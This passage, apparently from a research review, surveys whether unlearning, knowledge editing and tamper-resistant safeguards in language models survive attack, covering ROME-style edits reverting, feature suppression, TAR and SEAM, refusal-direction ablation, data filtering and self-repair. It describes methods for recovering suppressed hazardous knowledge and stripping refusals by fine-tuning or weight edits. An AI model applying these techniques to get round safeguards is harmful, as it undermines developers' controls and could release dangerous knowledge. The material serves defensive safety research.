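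They also tested whether the edited models still represented the original sports, using probes trained on athletes whose sports hadn't been changed. After edits located by output tracing, the probes identified an edited athlete's original sport from the early layers with almost 100 percent accuracy, even though the model no longer gave it as the answer. After lookup edits, the probes found the original sport least often, and the new sport appeared in earlier layers and more consistently. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training the whole model or all the MLP layers worked about as well.

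The probe results are consistent with extraction edits leaving the fact in place. They are weaker evidence that lookup edits delete it, because Guo and colleagues used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers. Deeb and Roger point out that probes also fail to find hazardous knowledge in RMU models, although jailbreaks can still get it out.

One of Guo and colleagues' further tests supports the explanation less well. It examined which weights an edit switches off when it can choose freely among the parts it was given. They report that with output tracing, the edit concentrates on extraction. With causal tracing, it switched off 0.15 percent of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 0.13 percent of those in the lookup MLPs, a tiny difference. Causal tracing had also selected some of the lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B. The advantage of lookup edits is therefore better supported than this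 explanation of why the other edits fail.

None of these tests used an attack designed around a lookup edit. Guo and colleagues edited only the MLP layers because earlier research had found that MLPs do most of the lookup, but they also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the models represented an athlete's sport. An attacker who knew this could start by searching those heads for any remaining knowledge.

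The results partly settle the dispute over localization. Hase and colleagues were right that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. In these tests, edits guided by it often did worse than edits made without localization. But location can still matter, since lookup edits held up best when the question format changed.

### Edits that revert or rest on shortcuts

Many editing methods since ROME also locate a fact and change a few matrices, and most score close to 100 percent on standard tests. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the new answers persist when the context changes. They edited facts in three models with seven methods, then preceded each question with background on the old answer, repetitions of it, or another question that mentioned it.

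After editing with either of two recent methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to at least 94 percent of plain questions. When background text came before the question, the model reverted to the old answer 70 percent of the time with PMET, 73 percent with AlphaEdit and 55 percent with ROME. The leading question had less effect, with reversion rates between 29 and 40 percent across the seven methods.

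These rates don't apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test from facts that had already reverted after editing with ROME or one of two other methods. They didn't use PMET or AlphaEdit to select the facts, but edits made with those methods reverted more often than ROME's under the background text. The weakness therefore doesn't seem specific to one method.

Xie and colleagues traced the old answer through the edited models. It was weak at the subject's name in the early layers, and certain attention heads in later layers then added it at the end of the prompt. These heads caused part of the reversion, since switching them off in the ROME-edited Llama lowered the old answer's average probability from 57 to 36 percent, but raised the new answer's only from 16 to 21 percent.

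All three kinds of added text concern the old answer, so the heads may have copied it from the prompt. The weak signal at the subject's name fits that explanation. The result therefore doesn't establish that the old fact was still stored in the weights. An attacker also has to know the old answer to write such a prompt, so the method is of little use for extracting a secret. But the method is a serious problem for a developer who wants a corrected fact to stay corrected.

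Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edits with simpler changes to the question that require no knowledge of the old answer. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, then negated the questions. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then avoid "English" when completing a sentence about a language that was *not* her native one. On one standard set of facts, edited versions of Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 96–98% of ordinary questions and still gave it to 67–77% of negated ones.

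Liu and colleagues argue that these edits create a shortcut from a name to a new answer, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Their figures don't support their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four of their datasets. On one dataset, the edited Llama gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 percent of negated questions. On the same dataset, it did worse when the edit contained the negation and the question didn't, with errors on 34 to 56 percent. Unedited language models also mishandle negation, so the edits may not cause every mistake.

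In their other test, which bears more directly on deletion, they stated the new fact and asked the model whether it was true. Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes many facts at once, gave the new answer to 93 percent of direct questions but correctly judged the same facts only 37 percent of the time. The other eight methods scored between 27 and 36 percent on that set of facts. The models could complete a sentence with the new fact and then reject it as false, which suggests that the old knowledge still influenced some of their answers.

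Both studies used static attack prompts that anyone could try without studying a particular edit. An attacker who did study the edit could presumably do better, which makes the failures more worrying.

### Suppressing sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders split a layer's activations into features, which are finer targets than a whole layer or matrix. One feature might respond to text about viruses, and a developer could suppress it without disturbing the rest of the layer. Many methods suppress features only while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the suppression. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) makes the change permanent by fine-tuning the model.

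CRISP first runs the model on hazardous text and on harmless text from the same field. For each feature, it computes

difference = tokens where the feature is active in hazardous text − tokens where it is active in harmless text

ratio = total activation on hazardous text ÷ total activation on harmless text

CRISP first picks the features that are active on many more hazardous tokens than harmless ones. Of these, it keeps the features whose total activation on hazardous tokens, divided by their total activation on harmless tokens, passes a threshold. For example, a feature active on 900 hazardous tokens and 100 harmless ones, with total activations of 1,800 and 60, has a difference of 800 and a ratio of 30. CRISP then trains small additions to the weights to suppress the selected features on hazardous text. Other training objectives hold the activations on harmless text near their original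 values and keep the model's writing coherent.

Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and compared it with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to treat the unwanted topic like a harmless one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with fluency scored from 0 to 2:

| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
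|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |

CRISP reduced accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions to near the 25 percent expected from guessing and did the least damage elsewhere, though the edited model's writing about biology became noticeably less fluent. The advantage was smaller for cybersecurity, where CRISP's combined score on Gemma-2-2B was 49.0, lower than the unedited model's 52.6.

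The features are also less precise than their labels suggest. One that CRISP suppressed in Gemma-2-2B had an automatically generated label about flowers but was also active on text about viral replication. Another, labeled as being about financial crises, was active on text about poisonings and terrorist attacks. Suppressing such a feature may affect the model's output on harmless topics, and other features may carry some of the hazardous knowledge.

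Ashuach and colleagues call robustness to adversarial extraction an open question, and their comparison includes no attack. The edited model does badly on multiple-choice questions, but so do RMU models, and Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had suppressed. Caution is also warranted because the layers where CRISP suppresses features include layer 24 of Llama's 32, while Guo and colleagues found knowledge of athletes' sports in the first eight layers of a closely related model. Fine-tuning could quiet a late feature either by removing the knowledge that activates it or by blocking the signal before it reaches that feature. A relearning test on independent facts would help show which happened.

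A 2025 survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim to suppress its effects. It puts edits based on sparse autoencoders and on localization in the suppression group. A method's aim can be a poor guide to what it achieves. The survey counts gradient difference as removal, but that was one of the methods after which at least 88 percent of accuracy came back.

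ARIA, the method in Li, Duan and colleagues' *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), leaves the model's weights and the knowledge stored in them unchanged. While the model writes, a detector measures how often each sparse autoencoder feature is active, its peak activation, and how strongly it is active in the first 64 tokens. If these measurements suggest that the model is using forbidden knowledge, ARIA replaces the response with "I don't know."

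ARIA cut a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 32.8 percent to zero, while the model's general knowledge score fell by only half a point. But guessing would get about 25 percent of the cybersecurity questions right, so the model already had little hazardous knowledge. Its score fell to zero because the detector interrupted nearly every answer, including the lucky guesses, so the score doesn't indicate that the model lost what it knew.

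Li and colleagues then tried three kinds of attack on ARIA: asking the same question up to 64 times, rewriting the prompts in several ways, and fine-tuning the model further with the detector still in place. Accuracy never rose above 0.25 percent. Random guessing would almost certainly answer a four-choice question correctly at least once in 64 attempts, so the repeated-question test confirms that the detector is very consistent on questions like those it was trained to catch.

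None of the three attacks was tailored to the detector, but the paper's analysis suggests how one could be. Li and colleagues examined false alarms on harmless questions and found that some of the responsible features tracked an answer's style, such as a confident opening phrase, instead of its subject. A detector that relies partly on style might miss the same knowledge in an unfamiliar style. The rewritten prompts did include a request for bare answers, and ARIA still caught those, but nobody used the detector's score to search for a style it would miss. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with the weights can skip that search and run the model without the detector, with all the knowledge still there.

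## What survives when the attacker can retrain the model?

Deeb and Roger retrained edited models to test how much hidden knowledge remained. An attacker can do the same to recover it, and downloadable weights make this easy. The attacker can copy the model, retrain it privately as often as they like, and keep only the version that works. The developer never sees the failed attempts and can't withdraw the model afterwards. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, monitor replies and close accounts, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* points out that these controls don't work on a model people run themselves.

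Retraining can also be very cheap. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier attack that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples and costing less than $0.20. In Brugere and colleagues' comparison, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning brought every defense's harm score to within 0.07 of the undefended model's.

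### Rehearsing the attack during training

TAR applies the idea of adversarial training to changes in the weights. After a first stage similar to RepNoise, the main training repeats a cycle 750 times. In each cycle, the developer fine-tunes temporary copies of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, measures how well the attacks worked, and adjusts the original weights so that they would work less well. The goal is to find weights θ that

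minimize λ × average over attacks of danger(attack(θ)) + retain loss(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The retain loss keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to their original values.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because tracing how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps may not be feasible. Suppose the attack moves one weight from 2 to 5. TAR computes which way to move the weight from 5 to make the attacked model less dangerous, then applies that correction to the original 2.

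How well TAR works depends heavily on how it measures danger. An early version made the attacker's training error as large as possible. The model learned to make the error rise sharply during the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually held up through all 64 steps.

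*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* tests TAR on Llama-3-8B against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With TAR, accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 28.1 percent before the attacks to an average of 35.2 percent after them. With RMU, it rose from 31.2 to 64.9 percent, close to the undefended model's 70.5 percent. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary refusal training.

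An attacker's best result can be far above these averages. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the released TAR model, using five random seeds for each. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45 percent accuracy. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60 percent. RepNoise was also vulnerable. In two of its original test settings, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

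Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR had failed. In those attacks, the gradients became enormous in the first few steps, and the researchers suspect that this damaged the model before it could relearn anything. An attack designed to avoid this early jump in the gradients recovered the knowledge reliably. TAR therefore seems to have kept some of the flaw its designers had tried to remove. Like many of the old image defenses, it mainly disrupted the attacker's search. Fine-tuning on text whose content TAR was supposed to preserve also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge.

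The released model was badly damaged too. Its score on arithmetic word problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and it often replied with nonsense to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is.

### Making the attack ruin the model

Wang and colleagues took a different approach with SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general abilities. Let a be the gradient of the model's error on harmful replies, and b the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −ηa, where η is the step size. This changes the error on harmless replies by about

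−η × (a · b)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradient of the attacker's training loss, a, and the gradient of the error on harmless tasks, b, point in opposite directions. Suppose a is (2, 1) and the step size η is 0.1. Without SEAM, b might be (1, 2). The dot product is then 4, so the attacker's step lowers the harmless error by 0.4, and the attacker gets a harmful model that still works well. If b is (−1, −2) instead, the dot product is −4 and the same step raises the harmless error by 0.4. SEAM also makes harmful replies less likely to begin with, so the attacker needs more steps, and each one damages the model further.

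In one test, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harm from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, and attacked it with examples from the other seven. The strongest attack gave an undefended Llama-2-7B a harm score of 77.5 percent. With SEAM, the harm score was zero, but the model's average on general ability tests had dropped from 50.9 to 26.6 percent, leaving the attacker with a nearly useless model. Before any attack, SEAM had lowered that average by less than a point.

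The weakest attack was the more successful one. It left SEAM's general ability score almost intact at 49.7 percent and raised its harm score to 11.7 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for the undefended model. This narrowly meets the criterion Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, which counts a model as compromised if its harm score exceeds 10 percent while its ability score stays above 30 percent.

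Destroying one copy also does little to deter an attacker, who still has the original download and can try again more gently. The attacker can also mix in harmless examples to keep the model working. Wang and colleagues tried this with data that was 20 percent harmful, and SEAM held the harm score to 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent without it. But when Kuo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with data that was 10 percent harmful, the attack success rate was 73.4 percent with SEAM, 50.4 percent with TAR, and 76.6 percent with no defense.

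The two tests used different models, judges and amounts of training, so they don't directly contradict each other. The source of the harmful examples may be an especially important difference. Wang and colleagues took both the defender's and the attacker's examples from BeaverTails, while Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on a different dataset. If SEAM works only when the attacker's data resembles the defender's, a developer can't rely on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work study attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

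### Attacks that skip retraining

Both TAR and SEAM guard against an attacker who fine-tunes the model. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues showed that someone with the weights could often get harmful answers without fine-tuning. They removed a refusal direction from one layer's weights at a time, at three strengths, which gave 96 versions of the attack on Llama-3.1-8B. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the 96 versions produced a harmful answer. On BeaverTails, the attack raised the success rate from 2 to 73 percent for SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent for TAR. The rate for the original model, with only its usual refusal training, rose from 13 to 85 percent.

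Giving an attacker 96 tries would make almost any model look worse, and the figures with no attack come from a single try. Kuo and colleagues therefore also tested smaller numbers of versions, chosen for how well they worked on a separate set of requests:

| Defense | No attack | Best single version | Ten versions | All 96 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 2% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |

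One well-chosen edit was enough to break SEAM on most requests, so its failure doesn't depend on the generous counting. A single edit hardly affected TAR on BeaverTails, and the 26 percent comes from adding up many edits that each worked on a few requests. An attacker with the weights can still run all 96 edits and read the answers, so the 26 percent figure is fair for a patient attacker.

The table may overstate TAR's resistance. In another experiment by Kuo and colleagues, with a different judge and a different set of BeaverTails requests, removing the refusal direction succeeded 83 percent of the time against TAR, 98 percent against SEAM and 99 percent against the original model. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 68.0 to 47.4 percent, so some of the low attack success rates against it may be due to the model becoming worse at answering anything.

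In Kuo and colleagues' explanation, the model learned harmful information during its original training, and harmful fine-tuning mostly removes the refusals that keep it from using that information. A defense that only makes fine-tuning difficult leaves the information available to anyone who can remove the refusals another way. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in three other models, one with a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks on prompts and activations substantially increased the share of harmful replies without any training.

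### Tampering as a test for private models

Retraining can also be useful to a developer who never plans to release the weights, because testers can retrain a copy of the model to see what it might still know. Che and colleagues studied how well the results of such tampering predict those of text attacks. They trained 64 versions of Llama-3-8B, taking eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods, and added the public TAR model. They ran text and tampering attacks on all 65.

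The table shows results for the best checkpoint from five of the methods. The first three numeric columns give accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 0.25, and the last gives a quality rating for the model's answers in ordinary conversation.

| Method | Before attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
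| Circuit breakers | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points on six of the eight methods. TAR resisted the attacks, but its answers were barely usable. Its accuracy of 36 percent is also much lower than the 60 percent that Qi and colleagues reached, probably because their attacks ran for 1,000 steps. A defense that withstands a short attack may still fail under a longer one.

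The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also tested a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not access, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Developers can therefore use fine-tuning attacks to make a cautious estimate of what text attacks might get out of a model. The estimate is often far too pessimistic, as the circuit-breaker row shows, so a model that fails the test may still be hard to attack with text. Passing the test is much better evidence that a model resists text attacks than a list of prompts that failed to break it.

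Milder tampering, such as shifting the activations, deleting some of the weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, better predicted which models text attacks would hurt most. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under text attack. Including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83. All the models came from Llama-3-8B, and many were checkpoints from the same training run, so the 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent ones would. In a similar study of jailbreaks, with only nine models, fine-tuning again tended to do better than text attacks, but the researchers found no clear correlation between the two.

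### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

If retraining works by uncovering knowledge that is already in the weights, a developer might do better to keep that knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed between 8 and 10 percent of the documents. A looser version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the word list had flagged. The filtered models trained on as much text as an unfiltered model and did about as well on general tests.

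It was hard to measure whether a model lacked hazardous knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard set of hazardous biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

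The attackers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as the best defenses added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This is the strongest result against retraining so far, which makes sense because the attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than recover knowledge it already has.

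The attack was still small. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used about 0.06 percent as much text as the original training, so an attacker could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and note that the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. But an attacker doesn't need expert-written test questions, and much of the collection is biology papers. Filtering has also been tested only on fairly weak models and with multiple-choice questions. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it is allowed to learn.

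Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behavior. Other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. Facts about a particular virus, by contrast, come from a small number of documents that a filter can remove.

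A developer who has already trained a model can't filter its data, but could use distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a randomly initialized student to copy a teacher that has gone through unlearning. The teacher may still have the unwanted knowledge in its weights, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, where that knowledge no longer appears. O'Brien and colleagues regard this work as a successful proof of concept, though it covers only models with at most 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the student trains for as many steps as the original model did.

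This works only if the teacher is good. *DUET* (2026), which presents another distillation method, tested a teacher whose unlearning had gone too far. The student that copied it forgot little of what it was supposed to forget and lost much of its general knowledge. Copying the teacher only on the unwanted material worked better, but not as well as using a teacher with its other abilities intact.

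*Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer chooses in advance, instead of searching for it in a finished model. During training, a mask controls which weights each piece of text can change. Suppose a document on a dangerous virus produces a gradient of (0.4, −0.2) for two weights. Multiplying by the mask (0, 1) gives (0, −0.2), so the document changes only the second weight. If all such documents train the same small region, the developer can delete that region before release and keep a full version for trusted users. The released model's resistance to retraining depends on how much of the knowledge ends up elsewhere, for example from documents that nobody labeled as dangerous. A relearning test after the deletion would measure this resistance directly.

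### Supplying what the model lacks

If an attacker can't extract knowledge from a model, they can supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They could use facts they had never learned, as an agent with a search tool would.

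Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely prevented this, because they also disrupt the processing of hazardous text in the prompt. The combination also resisted several other attacks better than either defense alone. But when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, every defense failed, including the combination.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. This limits the harm a model can add when the danger lies in a single fact that is easy to look up. The point is less reassuring when an attacker has the documents but lacks the skill to interpret them or combine them into a plan, because filtering removes facts but not the model's general ability to reason about them.

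## Why do attackers find another route to the same behavior?

Attackers can supply knowledge that a model lacks, but they could bypass most failed edits without doing so because the model already contained another way to produce the behavior. Researchers have several explanations for these other routes, and whether a better edit could last depends on which explanation is right.

### A model with two routes

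Suppose a model behaves harmfully whenever two internal signals, a and b, add up to more than 1. A normal harmful request gives a = 1.8 and b = 0.2, for a total of 2. If a researcher disables signal a, the total falls to 0.2 and the behavior stops. Localization would support this edit, because signal a supplied 90 percent of the total.

Whether the edit lasts depends on how high b can go, which none of these measurements covers. If an attacker can find a request that raises b to 1.1, the behavior returns. If b can never exceed 0.5, the attacker can't bring it back. When several routes remain, the edit is durable only if

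max over allowed inputs x of [ b₁(x) + b₂(x) + … ] ≤ 1

where each b is the strength of a remaining route in the edited model. It may not be enough to bound the routes one at a time. Three routes that can each reach 0.4 could total 1.2, if a single input can raise them all.

The allowed inputs depend on the threat model. An attacker who can retrain the model can strengthen b directly or switch a back on. None of the language-model edits described so far has a bound like this, even for text inputs.

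### Self-repair

When researchers disable part of a language model, other parts often partly compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's favored answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The model's training had never involved switching parts off at random, so such training can't explain the compensation.

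Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families. The effect varied greatly between tokens and sometimes more than made up for what was lost by removing the head. Perhaps 30 percent of it came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its answer. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what is left.

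The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much of the signal for that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

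Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to find a backup, because a backup that does nothing until the main heads fail can look exactly like an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

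A hidden backup route could make an edit look safer than it is. In the two-route model, disabling the first route might raise b from 0.2 to 0.9 on the same request. The edit would pass an ordinary test because the behavior would still be absent, but the attacker would now need to add only a little over 0.1 to b instead of 0.8. This is a good reason to search the edited model again, as Coalson and Hong did when they trained models to spread refusal over many directions.

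Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied those neurons' signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). If another part of the model were a dormant backup, its contribution E should stay flat and then jump. Instead, most contributions changed in a nearly straight line:

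E = own + γλ

Suppose a neuron has an own value of 1 and a γ of −3. Normally it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the answer. Without the main signal, it contributes 1. The neuron was opposing the main signal all along, so its contribution rises when that signal is gone, which makes it appear to compensate for the loss. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one.

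This account is more encouraging for defenders because they can partly predict a fixed counterweight from the model's weights before making an edit. But Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear relationship only within the normal range of activations, and an attacker may be able to push activations outside that range.

Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed about 0.5 logits of signal from models of different sizes on the task with Mary and John. A model with 410 million parameters made up the whole loss, while one with 12 billion was still about 0.38 logits short. This result comes from one simple task, and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

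None of these studies involved an attacker, and self-repair can't fully explain why edits fail under attack. Self-repair happens on ordinary inputs, so a developer would notice if it completely undid an edit, yet most of the edits that attackers broke had worked well on ordinary inputs. The research does show that models often have other components that can support a behavior, and that a search of the unedited model can miss them.

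### Features that share directions

An attacker still has to strengthen a remaining route. Superposition, the researchers' term for packing in more features than there are dimensions, may provide a way, because activating one feature then slightly activates those that overlap with it. Usually few features are active at once and the interference is small, but an attacker can choose many features that all push the same way:

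interference = δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + …

Here δ is how strongly the attacker activates a feature, and ε is the feature's overlap with the target direction. A feature with an activation of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.05 adds 0.01. A hundred such features add 1, which raises b from 0.2 to 1.2 in the two-route model.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that a small network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, but drew no firm conclusion about real models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. In their small networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions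 more accurately, which they take as an indirect sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last layer they examined. They had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they couldn't test whether it caused the vulnerability there.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers in which they controlled how many directions the classes had to share. When every class had its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In another test, they kept one class's direction perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. They also trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier that had to represent all ten classes in a narrow layer. The narrower the layer, the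 less robust the classifier became, even after they adjusted for its lower accuracy on unattacked images.

The evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses:

effective features = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is one feature's share of the total activation. Four equally active features count as 4, so a layer with two neurons holds 2 features per neuron. If one feature has 70 percent of the activation and the other three have 10 percent each, the four count as 2.56, or about 1.3 per neuron.

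Adversarial training raised this number on simple tasks with plenty of spare capacity, even as it made the network more robust, but lowered it on harder tasks or in smaller networks. Gorton and Lewis's result for ResNet18 fits the pattern for harder tasks, since those models classified a large and varied set of photographs. If superposition were the only source of vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower the number. Superposition therefore seems to be one source among others, whose importance depends on the network and the task.

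Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, lists several rival explanations, including the theory that networks rely on patterns in the data that are useful but too subtle for people to notice. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* instead attributes adversarial vulnerability to training that makes too little progress along directions in which the data rarely vary.

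Nearly all of this evidence comes from toy networks and image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust every input value slightly. Text gives attackers less control, and Stevinson and colleagues warn that jailbreaks may be unable to activate the right combination of features. Superposition is a plausible reason for a language-model edit to fail, but these studies don't show that it explains any of the jailbreaks that defeated such an edit.

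### Routes that ordinary inputs don't show

Localization shows which parts of a model matter on the inputs researchers tried. In the two-route model, it correctly shows that the first route matters most on normal requests, but not how strong the second could become.

A circuit can match the full model well on average and still be badly wrong on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the models they are meant to explain. One of these circuits predicts the name of the next argument in a function's documentation. On one of its worst inputs, the full model correctly predicted "node" and the circuit predicted "file".

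This explanation fits two of the earlier failures, in which researchers found a real signal in one setting and the attack succeeded in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier worked on single messages but not after a long conversation. CounterSteer acts while a model processes its input, but parameter manipulation seems to take effect while the model generates its output.

### Suppression that leaves the ability in place

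An edit can also block a behavior without removing the ability behind it, so an attacker only has to find a way around the block. The strongest evidence that the ability can remain comes from Deeb and Roger's relearning tests, which recovered most of the supposedly forgotten facts.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a smaller study from December 2025, compared suppressing features at run time with suppressing them during fine-tuning. Enkhbayar first fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code that carried warnings not to use it. The model then wrote insecure code 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent before fine-tuning and 83.3 percent when the training examples had no warnings. Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder to find four features that were unusually active when a model wrote such code. Clamping them to zero at run time left the rate of insecure code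 at 88 percent. Fine-tuning the model with the same features clamped reduced the rate to zero, with a modest loss of general coding ability.

Enkhbayar's explanation is that redundant circuits compensate when the features are clamped at run time, whereas training changes the weights that produce the behavior. Enkhbayar didn't test for such circuits, and other explanations are possible. Making the four features two or five times stronger had no significant effect either, so they may accompany the behavior without causing it. The successful method also involved extra training, which may explain some of the improvement. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the only behavior tested was writing insecure code. Nobody tried to bring the behavior back with an adaptive attack, so the result of zero on ordinary prompts is promising but isn't yet evidence of durability.

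### What full knowledge of a mechanism gives an attacker

Perhaps edits fail because researchers understand the mechanisms too poorly. Modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, is a good test of this idea because researchers know in unusual detail how small networks do it. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can represent each number as an angle, with 30 degrees per hour. Nine is 270 degrees and five is 150, which add up to 420 degrees, or 60 after a full turn, and 60 degrees is two o'clock. The network adds the angles with a standard identity:

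cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It uses several of these clocks, which turn at different speeds, or frequencies, and picks the answer on which they agree best.

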